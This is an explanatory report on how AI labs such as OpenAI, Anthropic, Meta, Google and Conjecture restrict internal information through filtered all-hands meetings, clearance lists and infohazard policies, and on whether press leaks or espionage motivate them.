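# Internal Compartmentalization at AI Labs as a Response to Press Leaks

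## What AI labs tell their staff and which leaks they fear

Compartmentalization means dividing information inside an organisation so that each person can reach only part of it. Intelligence agencies routinely work this way. AI labs, the companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that build the most capable AI models, at first let many employees read work that had little to do with their own jobs. Leaders now say less at some company meetings, fewer people get clearance for sensitive projects, and labs have closed some code, documents and chat channels to most staff.

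AI labs compartmentalize partly because of leaks to journalists and partly, perhaps more, because they fear spies and rival companies. The public record is often not enough to separate these motives. Compartmentalization also affects safety, because employees cannot notice problems in projects they cannot see.

### Why the labs began open

Machine learning developed in universities, where researchers talk freely about their work, and those who moved to the labs kept the habit. According to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to keep a fairly open research culture partly because it attracts employees and fosters the creativity that can lead to breakthroughs.

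The way OpenAI ran its research day to day supports the point about creativity. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked there from May 2024 until mid-2025, described it in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), on his site calv.info. When he asked about the roadmap for the next quarter, he was told there wasn't one. Researchers chose their own problems, promising small experiments went into bigger training runs, and teams formed around whoever had something working. The best research managers, in his account, connected many separate efforts and combined them in a larger model, which would be impossible if they couldn't see those efforts.

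Teams still duplicated work despite wide access. French-Owen recalled three or four competing prototypes of Codex, the company's coding agent, and half a dozen code libraries for much the same job. But wide access made it easier for people and results to move between teams. When the Codex team needed help to meet its launch date, two engineers from the ChatGPT side joined the next day.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described a different kind of openness. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he speaks to the whole company for an hour every two weeks, working from a three- or four-page document on the models, the products, the industry and geopolitics. Between meetings he writes on Slack, often about worries that employees have raised in internal surveys. He thinks a message loses much of its value when it passes down six levels of management, and he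 says he can be "entirely unfiltered" because Anthropic tries to hire people it trusts. The company had 2,500 employees at the time, so the arrangement depends on a large number of people keeping what he says confidential.

Even in the open years, when engineers could read the code of projects they had no part in, staff did not always know what their company planned to release. DT Next's *High-wire act* (2026), a New York Times article, described OpenAI employees who often learned of chief executive Sam Altman's plans from his social media posts, at the same time as the public. Some of them kept a private chat, jokingly named "Making Sam's Tweets Reality", where they worked out how to build what he had announced.

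### Five kinds of internal information

How much a lab shares with its staff, and which outsiders want the information, depends heavily on what kind of information it is. Most of the important information falls into five categories.

| Kind | What it covers | Who would most want it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numerical values that determine how a trained model behaves | Foreign states, rivals |
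| Technical secrets | Model architectures and training methods that a rival could copy without the weights | Rivals, foreign states |
| Product plans | Unreleased models and features, launch dates | Journalists, rivals |
| Strategy and leaders' remarks | Finances, deals, layoffs, what executives tell staff | Journalists, rivals |
| Safety findings | Test results, incidents, internal warnings about a model | Outside safety researchers, journalists |

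Anyone who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, but a reporter could do little with them. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei said Anthropic wanted an attack on the company to cost more than training a new model, and he conceded that a state that made stealing the weights its top priority would succeed. Guarding the weights restricts internal discussion little, since employees can use and test a model without being able to copy it. OpenAI says it keeps its weights out of its monorepo, the single shared repository that holds most of its code.

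Technical secrets are much harder to protect. Amodei's example was what Anthropic calls compute multipliers, changes to a model's architecture that make training more efficient, which has the same effect as having more computers. He said some secrets of this sort amount to a one-line equation. An employee can memorize that or type it into a chat channel, which is roughly how OpenAI lost some secrets in early 2023. According to the New York Times account reproduced in OODA Loop's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too* (2024), a hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but never got into the systems where the company houses and builds its models. OpenAI has since said that the intruder reached only Slack channels available to the whole company, which means every employee could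 read the design details.

Product plans are much less newsworthy after launch day, but interest in them is considerable until then. French-Owen mentioned Twitter users who run bots to catch signs of new OpenAI features. Strategy and leaders' remarks stay newsworthy for longer, and any meeting of the whole staff exposes them to leaks. In September 2026 Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could slow its development of cutting-edge AI, perhaps together with other labs. Ghaffary and Metz reported the remark that same week in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* (2026), citing people who asked Bloomberg not to name them. The remark mattered to the public, to legislators and perhaps to investors, since OpenAI had already filed confidential paperwork to sell shares, though a rival's engineers could not have used it to build anything.

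Safety findings have an audience that the other kinds of information mostly lack, namely safety reviewers, the people inside or outside a lab whose task is to judge whether a model or project is safe. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems, ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Most companies would consider that material sensitive, but a safety reviewer can hardly do without it.

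Safety findings and technical secrets overlap. Whether people can read a model's reasoning depends partly on its architecture, so a warning about unreadable reasoning may disclose how the model is built. On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful and revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused". *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that a leak investigation followed and that OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers it suspected of passing information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. In a note printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety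 researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders attributed the dismissals to the handling of sensitive information and denied that raising safety concerns had anything to do with them.

Anthropic agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices and systems and told its employees to share information with them. It excluded model architectures in advance because of the high risk of a leak.

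### Press leaks, commercial theft and espionage

These three losses differ in who ends up with the information. In a press leak, someone passes internal information to a journalist without authorisation. Commercial theft gives it to a rival company, and espionage gives it to a foreign state. Hacking is a method that can serve any of these purposes, and sometimes serves none of them. For example, OpenAI's executives believed that the 2023 intruder was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

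The Indian Express gave recent examples that did not involve reporters. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of taking thousands of pages of the company's confidential AI material to benefit China. In October 2026 the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. He had been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. If the charge holds up, the case will be hard to classify as either commercial theft or espionage, because the would-be employer was a business with ties to a ruling family.

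Unauthorised disclosure to an outside safety researcher fits none of the three definitions, because the researcher is neither a journalist nor a competitor. A company may still treat the disclosure as a step towards a press leak, as OpenAI apparently did when its investigators named an outside researcher as the suspected leaker. He denies giving confidential information to The Information.

### Keeping staff out and keeping them quiet

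Compartmentalization usually rests on a need-to-know rule, under which people get a piece of information only if their own task requires it. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that Anthropic applied this rule to its compute multipliers, so very few people could leak all of them, though more could leak one.

A lab can keep secrets from the public without compartmentalizing internally. After the 2023 breach at OpenAI, for example, executives told the whole staff about it at an all-hands meeting that April but decided not to tell the public. Two people familiar with the incident later described it to the New York Times. A lab can likewise leave safety research unpublished without restricting access to it internally. French-Owen thought that most of OpenAI's safety research was unpublished and that the company should release more of it, but colleagues may well have been able to read it.

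An employee who signs a nondisclosure agreement promises not to reveal what she knows, while a nondisparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) covered whistleblowers who objected to the nondisparagement agreements that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign. Staff at Google DeepMind in London have made a similar complaint about a clause that many of them accepted as a condition of being hired. They told the Washington Post that they have important information for the public and that the clause stops them from speaking openly, according to the Bulgarian article *Google сплашва служителите си* ("Google intimidates its employees"), which relays the Post's reporting. One said the clause's main purpose was intimidation, whether or not Google could enforce it.

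When a confidentiality agreement bars employees from disclosing what they know, a court or legislature can free them to speak by voiding the agreement. Neither has a comparable remedy for employees who were never told, since they have nothing to disclose and may not know there was anything to ask about.

### The problem of motive

The same restriction can work against reporters, rivals and spies. In the 2023 interview, Amodei said that if everyone in a company of a thousand people knows every secret, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and a spy too. He recommended the same remedy for both. A shorter access list therefore doesn't show which of these groups the company was worried about. The evidence on that question comes in three grades.

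- **Grade 1: the company named press leaks as the reason.** Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's staff at an all-hands in January 2025 that leaks were why the company had changed the way it took questions, according to audio that 404 Media obtained.
- **Grade 2: reporters, or others outside the management, inferred it.** Ferra.ru's *OpenAI усилила меры безопасности на фоне угроз шпионажа* (2025), on a Russian technology site, gave foreign competitors as the official reason for OpenAI's new restrictions and added, without a source, that frequent leaks might also have played a part.
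- **Grade 3: the company gave another reason.** OpenAI described measures that included its tents, projects that only cleared staff may see or discuss, as part of a broader investment in security, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* (2025) relayed from the Financial Times.

The evidence on Meta is unusually strong because a second document corroborates the recording. *'There Are Repercussions'* (Shibu, 2025) reported that the human resources department told employees it would skip questions whose answers "might be unproductive if they leak".

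OpenAI's 2025 restrictions fall under both grade 2 and grade 3. Here the company's own account deserves more weight than the guess, and the timing supports it. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* (2025), an excerpt from the Financial Times report, says the effort began in 2024 and accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. Still, the company's account may be incomplete. Protecting American technology from China is easier to announce than keeping employees away from reporters, so a company with both aims would have reason to mention only the first.

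French-Owen wrote that he regularly saw news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it internally, and that "as a result" it was a very secretive place. Because he worked there, his inference carries much more weight than a website's speculation, but his examples mix secrecy towards the public with internal compartmentalization. He could not tell outsiders in detail what he was working on, which is public secrecy. Slack workspaces with different permissions and closely guarded revenue figures are compartmentalization, but he gave no date or official explanation for either. When Gizmodo retold his post, it described information as "strictly compartmentalized" behind layered permissions, which is considerably firmer than what he wrote.

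There is also evidence that OpenAI investigates press leaks, but none that it has restricted internal access because of them. *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* (The Decoder, 2026) relays a report in The Information, based on one unnamed person, that the company's security team feeds published articles into a version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, Slack messages and email. The system finds files or channels that contain the published information and lists who could open them. Sharing information with fewer people would shorten that list, which gives OpenAI a reason to limit access.

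Even better records would not always show whether a lab restricted access because of press leaks or because of competitors. A technical secret published in a news story is immediately available to every rival and foreign government, so a lab that restricted access to its architectures after such a story could truthfully say it was protecting itself from competitors.

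## All-hands meetings with filtered questions and guarded answers

An all-hands is a meeting at which a company's leaders address the whole staff and usually take questions. In its most open form, employees post questions beforehand where colleagues can read and vote on them, and the chief executive answers them in order of votes while people comment on the livestream. Anyone who misses the meeting can watch the recording. Leaders who worry about leaks can take subjects off the agenda, control how questions are chosen, skip some of them, answer the rest more cautiously and stop people replaying the recording.

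Between them, Meta and Google have filtered questions and given guarded answers at all-hands meetings, and leaders at both companies cited press leaks as a reason. Both build AI models but employ far more people in other businesses, and the questions that caused trouble were mostly about politics and working conditions. Anthropic's chief executive says he still speaks to staff without much of a filter.

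### Meta's all-hands of 30 January 2025

Mark Zuckerberg had taken questions from staff for years before the first full recording leaked in 2019. GZERO Media's *The Most Surprising Parts of Mark Zuckerberg's Leaked Internal Meeting* describes the leak itself as surprising for that reason. Under the old format, an internal poll ranked the questions, and the results could be awkward. On 16 July 2020, during a pandemic and internal protests over racial injustice, one of the top questions was what the company planned to do about the free food that employees had lost by working from home. The Verge's *Facebook leaks show Mark Zuckerberg defending his decisions to angry employees* reports that there was no plan.

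By January 2025 the staff had more serious complaints. Zuckerberg had announced that "low-performers" would lose their jobs on 10 February. He had also loosened the rules on what users could post, ended the company's diversity programs and told the podcaster Joe Rogan that companies needed more "masculine energy". Before the meeting, one employee asked whether the new American president had influenced any of these changes.

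Digitpatrox's *Mark Zuckerberg tells Meta employees to ‘buckle up’ in internal meeting*, a copy of The Verge's report, says Meta skipped questions that might cause trouble if they leaked and turned off comments on the livestream. Employees could still vote on questions, but for the first time Meta hid which ones had the most votes. According to 404 Media, Zuckerberg took no direct questions, and the company used the votes to pick "main themes" for him to address.

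Hiding the ranking made skipped questions much harder to notice, because only the organisers could still see when a chief executive passed over the one with the most votes. Grouping questions into themes has a similar effect, since a leader can talk about layoffs in general without answering a pointed question about them.

Zuckerberg gave his reason before the questions began: "We try to be really open and then everything I say leaks. It sucks." He said he wouldn't discuss some subjects because they were "value-destroying for me to talk about", but he didn't name them. 404 Media noticed that he didn't mention Meta's $25 million settlement with Donald Trump, which the company had agreed to a day earlier. It is unclear whether human resources skipped a question about the settlement or nobody asked one.

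Zuckerberg was blunt on some of the most contentious matters. On the layoffs, he said the right thing was to "rip the band-aid off". He called Meta's old content rules "way out of the mainstream" and attributed the end of the diversity programs to the direction of the law. He had already said much of the rest in public. He gave the first official sales figure for Meta's smart glasses, more than a million in the previous year, but didn't mention a more expensive pair with a built-in display that Meta planned to release later in 2025, which The Verge knew about anyway. As far as an outsider can tell, he withheld that product plan and a legal settlement.

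### The Rosen memo and the leaks that followed

The contents of the meeting soon reached outlets including Business Insider, the New York Times and The Verge, according to The Daily Beast. The Daily Beast put the audience at more than 70,000 employees, but that was roughly Meta's entire workforce, so it is probably the number invited rather than the number who watched.

Later that day Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, warned staff in a memo that Meta would take "appropriate action, including termination" against any leaker it identified (Heath, *Meta warns that it will fire leakers in leaked memo*). Rosen added that the company had recently parted with employees who leaked confidential information and "exfiltrated sensitive documents". Taking files out of the company's systems is more serious than repeating what a chief executive told a large audience, and the memo doesn't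 establish that Meta had dismissed anyone only for repeating such remarks.

Rosen also argued that leaks demoralise colleagues and take time away from their work. Somebody promptly leaked his memo to The Verge too (Pringle, 2025, *Meta said it would fire staff who leaked company intel*).

Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, responded by posting a link to The Verge's story about the meeting in an internal group called "Let's Fix Meta". He wrote that he had seen the angry and sad reactions to the new format and shared "a sense of loss", but that the leak made it clear that the change "was the right call". He could also have defended the change if nothing had leaked, by crediting the new format.

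Bosworth made a better case the following week, in a question session with staff. The Verge also obtained a recording of that session, and Digitpatrox's *Meta CTO says the company is working to ‘catch’ leakers* reproduces The Verge's report. Employees often think a leak will pressure management to change course, he said, but "the opposite is more likely". If leaks got results, people would leak more, so a company that thinks ahead will refuse to reward them. That makes sense as deterrence, but it is hard on an employee with a good complaint. Once anyone leaks the complaint, management has a reason not to act on it, even if she had nothing to do with the leak.

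At the same session, an employee asked about a remark attributed to Zuckerberg, that companies need "less feminine energy", which he hadn't made in the interview. Bosworth told her at some length that it was "not acceptable" to criticise something she hadn't listened to. Critical questions could evidently still reach an executive in a smaller session, but colleagues who heard the exchange may well have become more careful about asking them.

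### Meta's meetings since 2025

It is unclear whether Meta has brought back the visible ranking or the comments, but the meetings continue and are still being recorded. IBTimes UK's *The $145 Billion Lie* (2026) reports leaked audio from a town hall on 2 July 2026, less than two months after Meta laid off about 8,000 people and reorganised itself around AI. Zuckerberg told staff that the company's work on AI agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" and that the reorganisation had been less "clean" than planned. He must have known from his experience in 2025 that his remarks could leak, yet he gave a fairly candid answer on a subject that mattered to investors.

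Bosworth was still holding weekly meetings in 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta CTO Says He'd Like to Sue Leakers* (2026), the workers' advocacy group More Perfect Union released a recording in which he told staff that Meta fires leakers "all the time" and that he would like to sue them. Meta has not commented on the recording.

Turning off comments doesn't stop a determined employee from being heard, either. In June 2026, someone interrupted a livestreamed call open to thousands of Meta staff and demanded that the hosts pass an insult to a senior executive, according to The Next Web's *‘It’s literally the gulag’*, which relays WIRED's account of a recording.

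### Google's weekly meeting becomes monthly

Google narrowed its company-wide meeting, TGIF, more than five years before Meta narrowed its own. Employees voted on questions and put them directly to executives. *Google moving away from weekly ‘TGIF’ company-wide meetings following leaks* (Li, 2019) reports that Google began to restrict playback after recordings of contentious sessions reached the press. A leaker can still record the meeting live, so such a restriction mostly affects employees who can't watch at that time, and Google had staff in many time zones.

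In November 2019 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees by email that TGIF was "not working in its current form". The email leaked, and GoogleWatchBlog's *Google TGIF* (2019) printed it in full. Pichai complained of "a coordinated effort to share our conversations outside of the company" after every meeting, which he said had made candid conversation on important topics harder. He also gave two reasons unrelated to leaks. Some employees came for product news and others for answers on different topics, so a mixed meeting served neither group well. Only about 25% of the staff watched in any given week, down from 80% a decade earlier.

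From 2020, TGIF would be monthly and cover product and business strategy, with questions limited to the topics under discussion. Separate town halls would cover workplace issues. Pichai also promised that senior leaders would appear more often at product-area meetings, where he said employees were more engaged.

Pichai's email is good evidence that leaks contributed to the decision, but it can't show how much. Even without leaks, Google might have met less often because the audience was shrinking, and held separate meetings because expectations were mixed. But a quarter of a workforce of more than 100,000 is still over 25,000 people, far too many for a confidential conversation.

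Some employees suspected another motive. Those who objected to what they saw as a crackdown on dissent told The Washington Post that the change was the latest obstacle to raising concerns in front of executives. The Post's report, which NDTV carried, quoted management only from the email, since Google declined to comment. At one TGIF the Post had covered the previous month, executives had to address the hiring of a former Homeland Security official, which was controversial among staff. Under the new rules, that subject would probably have gone to a town hall, if it came up at all. Both explanations could be true, since a dispute over a hire is the kind of conversation that an employee might record and a journalist might report.

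Google's emphasis on product-area meetings is closer to compartmentalization than anything Meta did in January 2025. Google employees who attend their own area's meetings and fewer company-wide ones hear more about their own work and less about everyone else's. At Meta, the whole staff still heard the same thing, but Zuckerberg told them less, so only the leadership and people already working on a matter knew what he withheld.

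In April 2024 Google also changed how staff submit questions. Its old system, Dory, let employees upvote one another's questions as written. The replacement, an AI tool called Ask, combines similar questions and summarizes them. Employees can still read the originals, but they can vote only on the summaries, and leaders respond to those. Several employees told Business Insider that the summaries were softer than the questions, according to Fortune (2024), and a Google spokesperson disputed this. One employee thought that executives wanted to keep damaging questions "from being seen by a larger audience". That is a guess about motive, and merging questions also has an innocent use. When people ask nearly the same thing in different words, their votes are split, and merging the questions shows the real level of interest. But a specific accusation can lose its force when it is combined with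 vaguer questions.

### Anthropic's "Dario Vision Quest"

Every two weeks, Dario Amodei gives a talk to the whole of Anthropic about what he and the rest of the leadership are thinking, then answers questions. A "large fraction" of the company attends, in person or online. Employees named the talk the Dario Vision Quest, or DVQ, a name Amodei told Patel in February 2026 he had resisted. He wants a reputation for acknowledging problems and for avoiding "corpo speak", his term for the defensive way companies often have to talk in public.

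Zuckerberg also said that he wanted to speak openly but concluded that he couldn't, while Amodei trusts his staff enough to think he can. Size may explain some of the difference, since Meta had about 28 times as many employees in January 2025 as Anthropic had when Amodei gave the interview, and therefore many more people who might call a reporter.

All of this comes from Amodei's own account of his meetings. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends 40% of his time on culture* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the same practice, but it draws on the podcast and so doesn't corroborate his account. Amodei didn't explain how he chooses among questions, whether employees can see what their colleagues have asked, or whether anyone can replay the session. It would help to know, because a chief executive can speak very frankly about topics he has picked himself.

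Within weeks of the interview, an internal memo in which Amodei called OpenAI's employees "gullible" leaked. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he apologised and walked the memo back. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, traced his habit of thinking aloud to the company's early days as a small research group, when he shared his views on Slack and trusted employees to keep them confidential. He kept the habit while Anthropic raised tens of billions of dollars from investors. The leaked text was a memo, not a recording of a DVQ, but both depend on the same trust. Quiroz-Gutierrez's June 2026 article does not establish whether the meetings went on unchanged after the leak, because an earlier version ran in February.

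### When colleagues never hear the question

A question that human resources filters out may still reach the chief executive privately, but the employee's colleagues won't see it. Under an open vote, a worried employee can see how many others share the worry, and the executives know that everyone else can see it too. Staff also see when a leader declines to answer. If the votes are hidden, many employees may have the same concern while each assumes that few others do.

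Employees can find other ways to see how many of them agree, such as a petition, but someone has to write and circulate it, and signing it is riskier than clicking on a question. In April 2026 Meta installed software on American employees' work laptops that logged keystrokes and took periodic screenshots to train its AI models. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against it. In the recording that More Perfect Union released, Bosworth appeared to say that the people who pushed back had "made the entire company worse". Meta paused the program in June, after an internal security review found that Meta had left the collected material accessible across roughly 45,000 database tables.

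Leaders, including Pichai and Zuckerberg, have argued in reply that leakers destroyed the candour first. Amodei's apology is a fair illustration of this argument. A chief executive who has to answer publicly for remarks he meant for his staff will probably choose his words more carefully next time, so the many employees who kept his confidence will hear less because a few others leaked.

This is a good reason to guard answers but a weaker reason to hide questions. Zuckerberg could have kept the ranking visible and told staff which questions he wouldn't answer because the answers would leak. Employees would have learned less about the company than they wanted, but they would still have known what their colleagues were asking. Meta might object that questions leak too. The Verge did publish the one about the president's influence, and a popular question followed by a flat refusal makes an easy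 news story. That would embarrass Meta but wouldn't reveal any secrets.

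## Project access by clearance list

A clearance list gives only some employees access to a project, so two engineers at neighbouring desks may know quite different things about what their company is building. This differs from a chief executive saying less at an all-hands, which keeps the same information from everyone in the audience.

A lab gives a project a code name, which lets people book meetings about it without describing it, and keeps a list of those who may know what the name stands for. Someone with authority over the project approves each addition. Members then "read in" the newcomer, a term from intelligence work for telling her what the project is and what she may not repeat. She must then check that a colleague is on the list before mentioning the project to him. Only people on the list can open the project's code and documents, and if the team has its own room, only their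 badges open the door.

Software can control who opens a folder or a door, but in conversation staff have to rely on memory and discretion. Conjecture, a start-up that researches how to keep AI systems under human control, tried to help its staff with a written record. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) gives every secret project an access document naming the people who know about it. Those people can use the document to check whether a colleague is cleared. No one else can open it, so outsiders can't use it to find out whom to press for details. Conjecture conceded that the document was a minor security risk.

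Conjecture also advised its staff on what a researcher should do if someone she may never get to talk to again describes, at an informal gathering, an idea closely related to her secret project. She can ask how far he has got, but she can't discuss the project or her own related ideas unless he joins the list first, and Conjecture regarded the resulting delay as a benefit.

### OpenAI's tent around Strawberry

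OpenAI's best-documented tent covered o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. The company developed it in 2024 under the code name Strawberry. Most of what is public about the tent comes from a July 2025 Financial Times report based on accounts from several unnamed people close to the company. Other outlets summarised that report, so their coverage doesn't independently confirm it.

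People working on o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who had been granted access, according to The Decoder. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that the rule applied in shared office space, where it presumably also made being overheard less likely. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI separated teams' code and data as well as their conversations. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, the tents kept even senior staff apart. City AM also reports that OpenAI kept sensitive projects such as o1 in isolated, offline environments. The other summaries treat offline computers as a separate security measure, so City AM may have merged the two.

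OpenAI has said much less under its own name. Two of its statements from 2024 are consistent with the report, though neither mentions tents. As part of the AI Seoul Summit in May, OpenAI (2024) published ten safety practices, including a need-to-know rule for its training environments and its most valuable "algorithmic secrets". That September, around the time of o1's release, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced "expanded internal information segmentation".

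OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that an internal service called AccessManager sends each request for access to the approvers named in that resource's policy. For sensitive resources, such as the storage that holds model weights, more than one person has to approve, and the permission expires after a set period unless someone renews it. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* calls this "least privilege", the security industry's term for giving researchers only the access their work requires. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI manages its tents through AccessManager. The software would suit that purpose, though it couldn't prevent staff from discussing a project in person.

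Tents also seem to have been exceptions in a company that remained rather open. OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, a job advertisement, tasks the manager with replacing "broad standing privilege" with access graded by risk, which suggests that many employees still had permanent access they didn't need. As late as November 2026, NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reported that anybody who could open the company's code could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate, restricted systems, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, a Romanian summary of Reuters' reporting.

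### What OpenAI was guarding against

The Financial Times reported that corporate espionage was the main concern. The opening of its report, which OODA Loop reproduces, links the overhaul to claims that Chinese rivals had targeted OpenAI. One person close to the security team said the release of DeepSeek's model in January 2025 had "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". OpenAI denied responding to any specific incident. A spokesperson told the newspaper only that the company was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs" and wanted to lead the industry.

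However, DeepSeek is an odd reason to limit which employees could discuss Strawberry. OpenAI accused the company of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anyone who can put enough questions to a released model can attempt this without knowing how its makers built it, so the limits would not have helped.

The dates don't fit either, because OpenAI put the tent around Strawberry in 2024, months before DeepSeek released its model. DeepSeek's progress may well have convinced OpenAI that its rivals were closer than it had thought and that its remaining secrets were worth more. That would explain why the company tightened its security in 2025, but not the original tent. OODA Loop's excerpt also mentions that American authorities warned technology start-ups in 2024 about foreign attempts to acquire their sensitive data, which fits the dates better.

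The link to press leaks is a reporter's inference. City AM referred to "whispers of internal leaks" and suggested that OpenAI might have problems at home as well as abroad, but it identified no leak and quoted nobody who made the connection. Futurism instead suspected Meta, because it was then recruiting OpenAI's developers with signing bonuses reportedly as high as nine figures. Meta's recruiting drive took place in mid-2025, so like DeepSeek's model it came too late to have prompted the tent around Strawberry, although a tent does limit how much a departing researcher can take to her next employer.

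Fear of press leaks could have led OpenAI to create the tent in 2024, but the newspaper's sources spoke of espionage.

### All-or-nothing and partial access

When a company keeps one clearance list for a whole project, each person gets access to all of it or none of it. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times about the tents. Suppose an engineer who allocates computing time needs to know how large a new model will be. The approver can give her access to everything, including a training method she doesn't need to know about, or tell her nothing. Approving everyone in her position makes the list longer and the secret harder to keep, while refusing them leaves them to plan without information they need.

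SiliconANGLE reports that the tents made collaboration between teams harder and slowed development. The public evidence is anecdotal, since OpenAI has published no measurement of the delay. The effect probably varied a lot between projects. French-Owen worked at OpenAI during the same period and saw engineers switch teams from one day to the next, which would have been difficult if every project had been a tent.

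OpenAI later moved towards partial access. The person who had complained said more people were getting the parts they needed without the rest over time. How the company divides a project and who decides which parts an employee needs are not public. Partial access also requires more administration. A project with ten parts may need ten decisions per person instead of the one needed for a single list, and members have to remember which colleague knows which part.

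In his 2023 interview with Patel, Amodei said Anthropic applied the need-to-know rule to each compute multiplier separately, and he compared the arrangement to those of intelligence agencies and resistance cells. Anthropic had introduced it over the previous few months, when it had only about 150 employees.

With a separate list for each technique, an engineer can learn about one improvement without learning about the others. But techniques can interact. Two changes that each make training cheaper may cancel out when combined, and only someone who knows about both can work out why. Presumably this is one reason Anthropic still had a few people who knew all the secrets.

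Amodei was answering a question about how Anthropic had kept its architecture from leaking when competitors had not, and he urged other companies to adopt the same measures. He mentioned leakers and spies but not journalists. The only result he claimed was that a leak would now be harder.

Conjecture considered restricting access to individual insights but chose to restrict whole projects and code repositories instead, because employees can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. It accepted that this would make more information secret than necessary. To compensate, project members could agree in writing on a "whitelist" of facts they could share more widely. Someone outside the project could then learn its general aim, for example, without joining its clearance list.

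Conjecture also considered giving a trusted person partial access to a secret project so that they could support the employees working on it. This person would know the project's outline but none of the technical details. Most employees socialised mainly with colleagues and often talked about work when they did, so a secret project could be isolating, and the company thought a stressed or lonely employee was more likely to give something away. It also considered giving people on secret projects some open work, but it promised neither measure.

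### Who approves an addition

At Conjecture, any member of a secret project could propose adding someone to it. The member first discussed the person with the project leader and then told all the current members, who could object. If anyone did, an "infohazard coordinator" made the final decision. The coordinator could also veto an addition that everyone had agreed to, but was supposed to do so only because of private information that counted against the person.

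The coordinator was Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, who had access to every secret project. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), a second published version of the rules, lists the job titles of the executives who would succeed him in the role. A coordinator who knows about every project can stop two secret teams from unknowingly doing the same work. The arrangement also meant that the chief executive judged disputes about his own company's secrets.

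The published rules included no way for a colleague to appeal if she was refused access. She might not know that anyone had proposed her, since Conjecture preferred that people outside a project not know what it was about or who worked on it. To avoid a conflict of interest, another senior executive would judge the case if someone suspected Leahy himself of deliberately leaking a secret, and Conjecture might bring in outsiders. The company made no similar arrangement for disputes about access.

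The rules also made it much easier to make a project secret than to disclose it. Conjecture had three levels of disclosure. Only named individuals could know about a "secret" project, whole groups could know about a "private" one, and anyone could know about a "public" one. Any employee could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Every member and the coordinator had to agree before the project could become private. Before it could become public, every member had to agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted experts outside the company. A single member could therefore keep a project secret indefinitely, though the coordinator could overrule her objection to adding a new colleague to the list.

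This asymmetry follows from what Conjecture feared. An infohazard is information that does harm by spreading. The policy covered only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Once such information is public, nobody can withdraw it. Even Conjecture's interest in a published technique for training models faster could count as an infohazard, because it might draw attention to the technique.

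Conjecture's policy explicitly excluded "PR hazards" and reputational hazards, so an executive couldn't properly use it to hide a finding that would merely embarrass the company in the press. Conjecture was mainly worried about accidental disclosure. It didn't expect the rules to stop spies and left that problem to later policies. The policy therefore doesn't fit neatly under press leaks, commercial theft or espionage. Employees could cite its written limits if a manager tried to classify too much.

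The procedure would be hard to copy at a much larger lab. Asking every member to consider each newcomer works well for a team of eight but would be slow for a project of several hundred people. Conjecture promised to review the rules every quarter, so its current practice may differ from the 2022 text.

### Meta's TBD Lab

Conjecture insisted that access to a secret was not a sign of status, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one didn't. At Meta, by contrast, people with access to the most guarded AI work had desks near Mark Zuckerberg's.

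TBD Lab ("to be determined") is one of four groups that Meta created within its Superintelligence Labs in 2025. Its task is to build frontier models, while the other groups handle products, infrastructure and long-term research. Meta's chief financial officer described it as a "few-dozen-people" team (The Star, *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers*, 2025).

Members of Meta's elite AI unit work in an area of the company's headquarters that requires special badge access, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Meta's elite AI unit sparks tension with old guard* (Bobrowsky, Hagey and Jin, 2025). The internal organisation chart omits their names but includes other people in Meta's AI organisation. Huang's *The People With Power at Meta Superintelligence Labs* found that staff had to pass through two layers of security to reach the lab.

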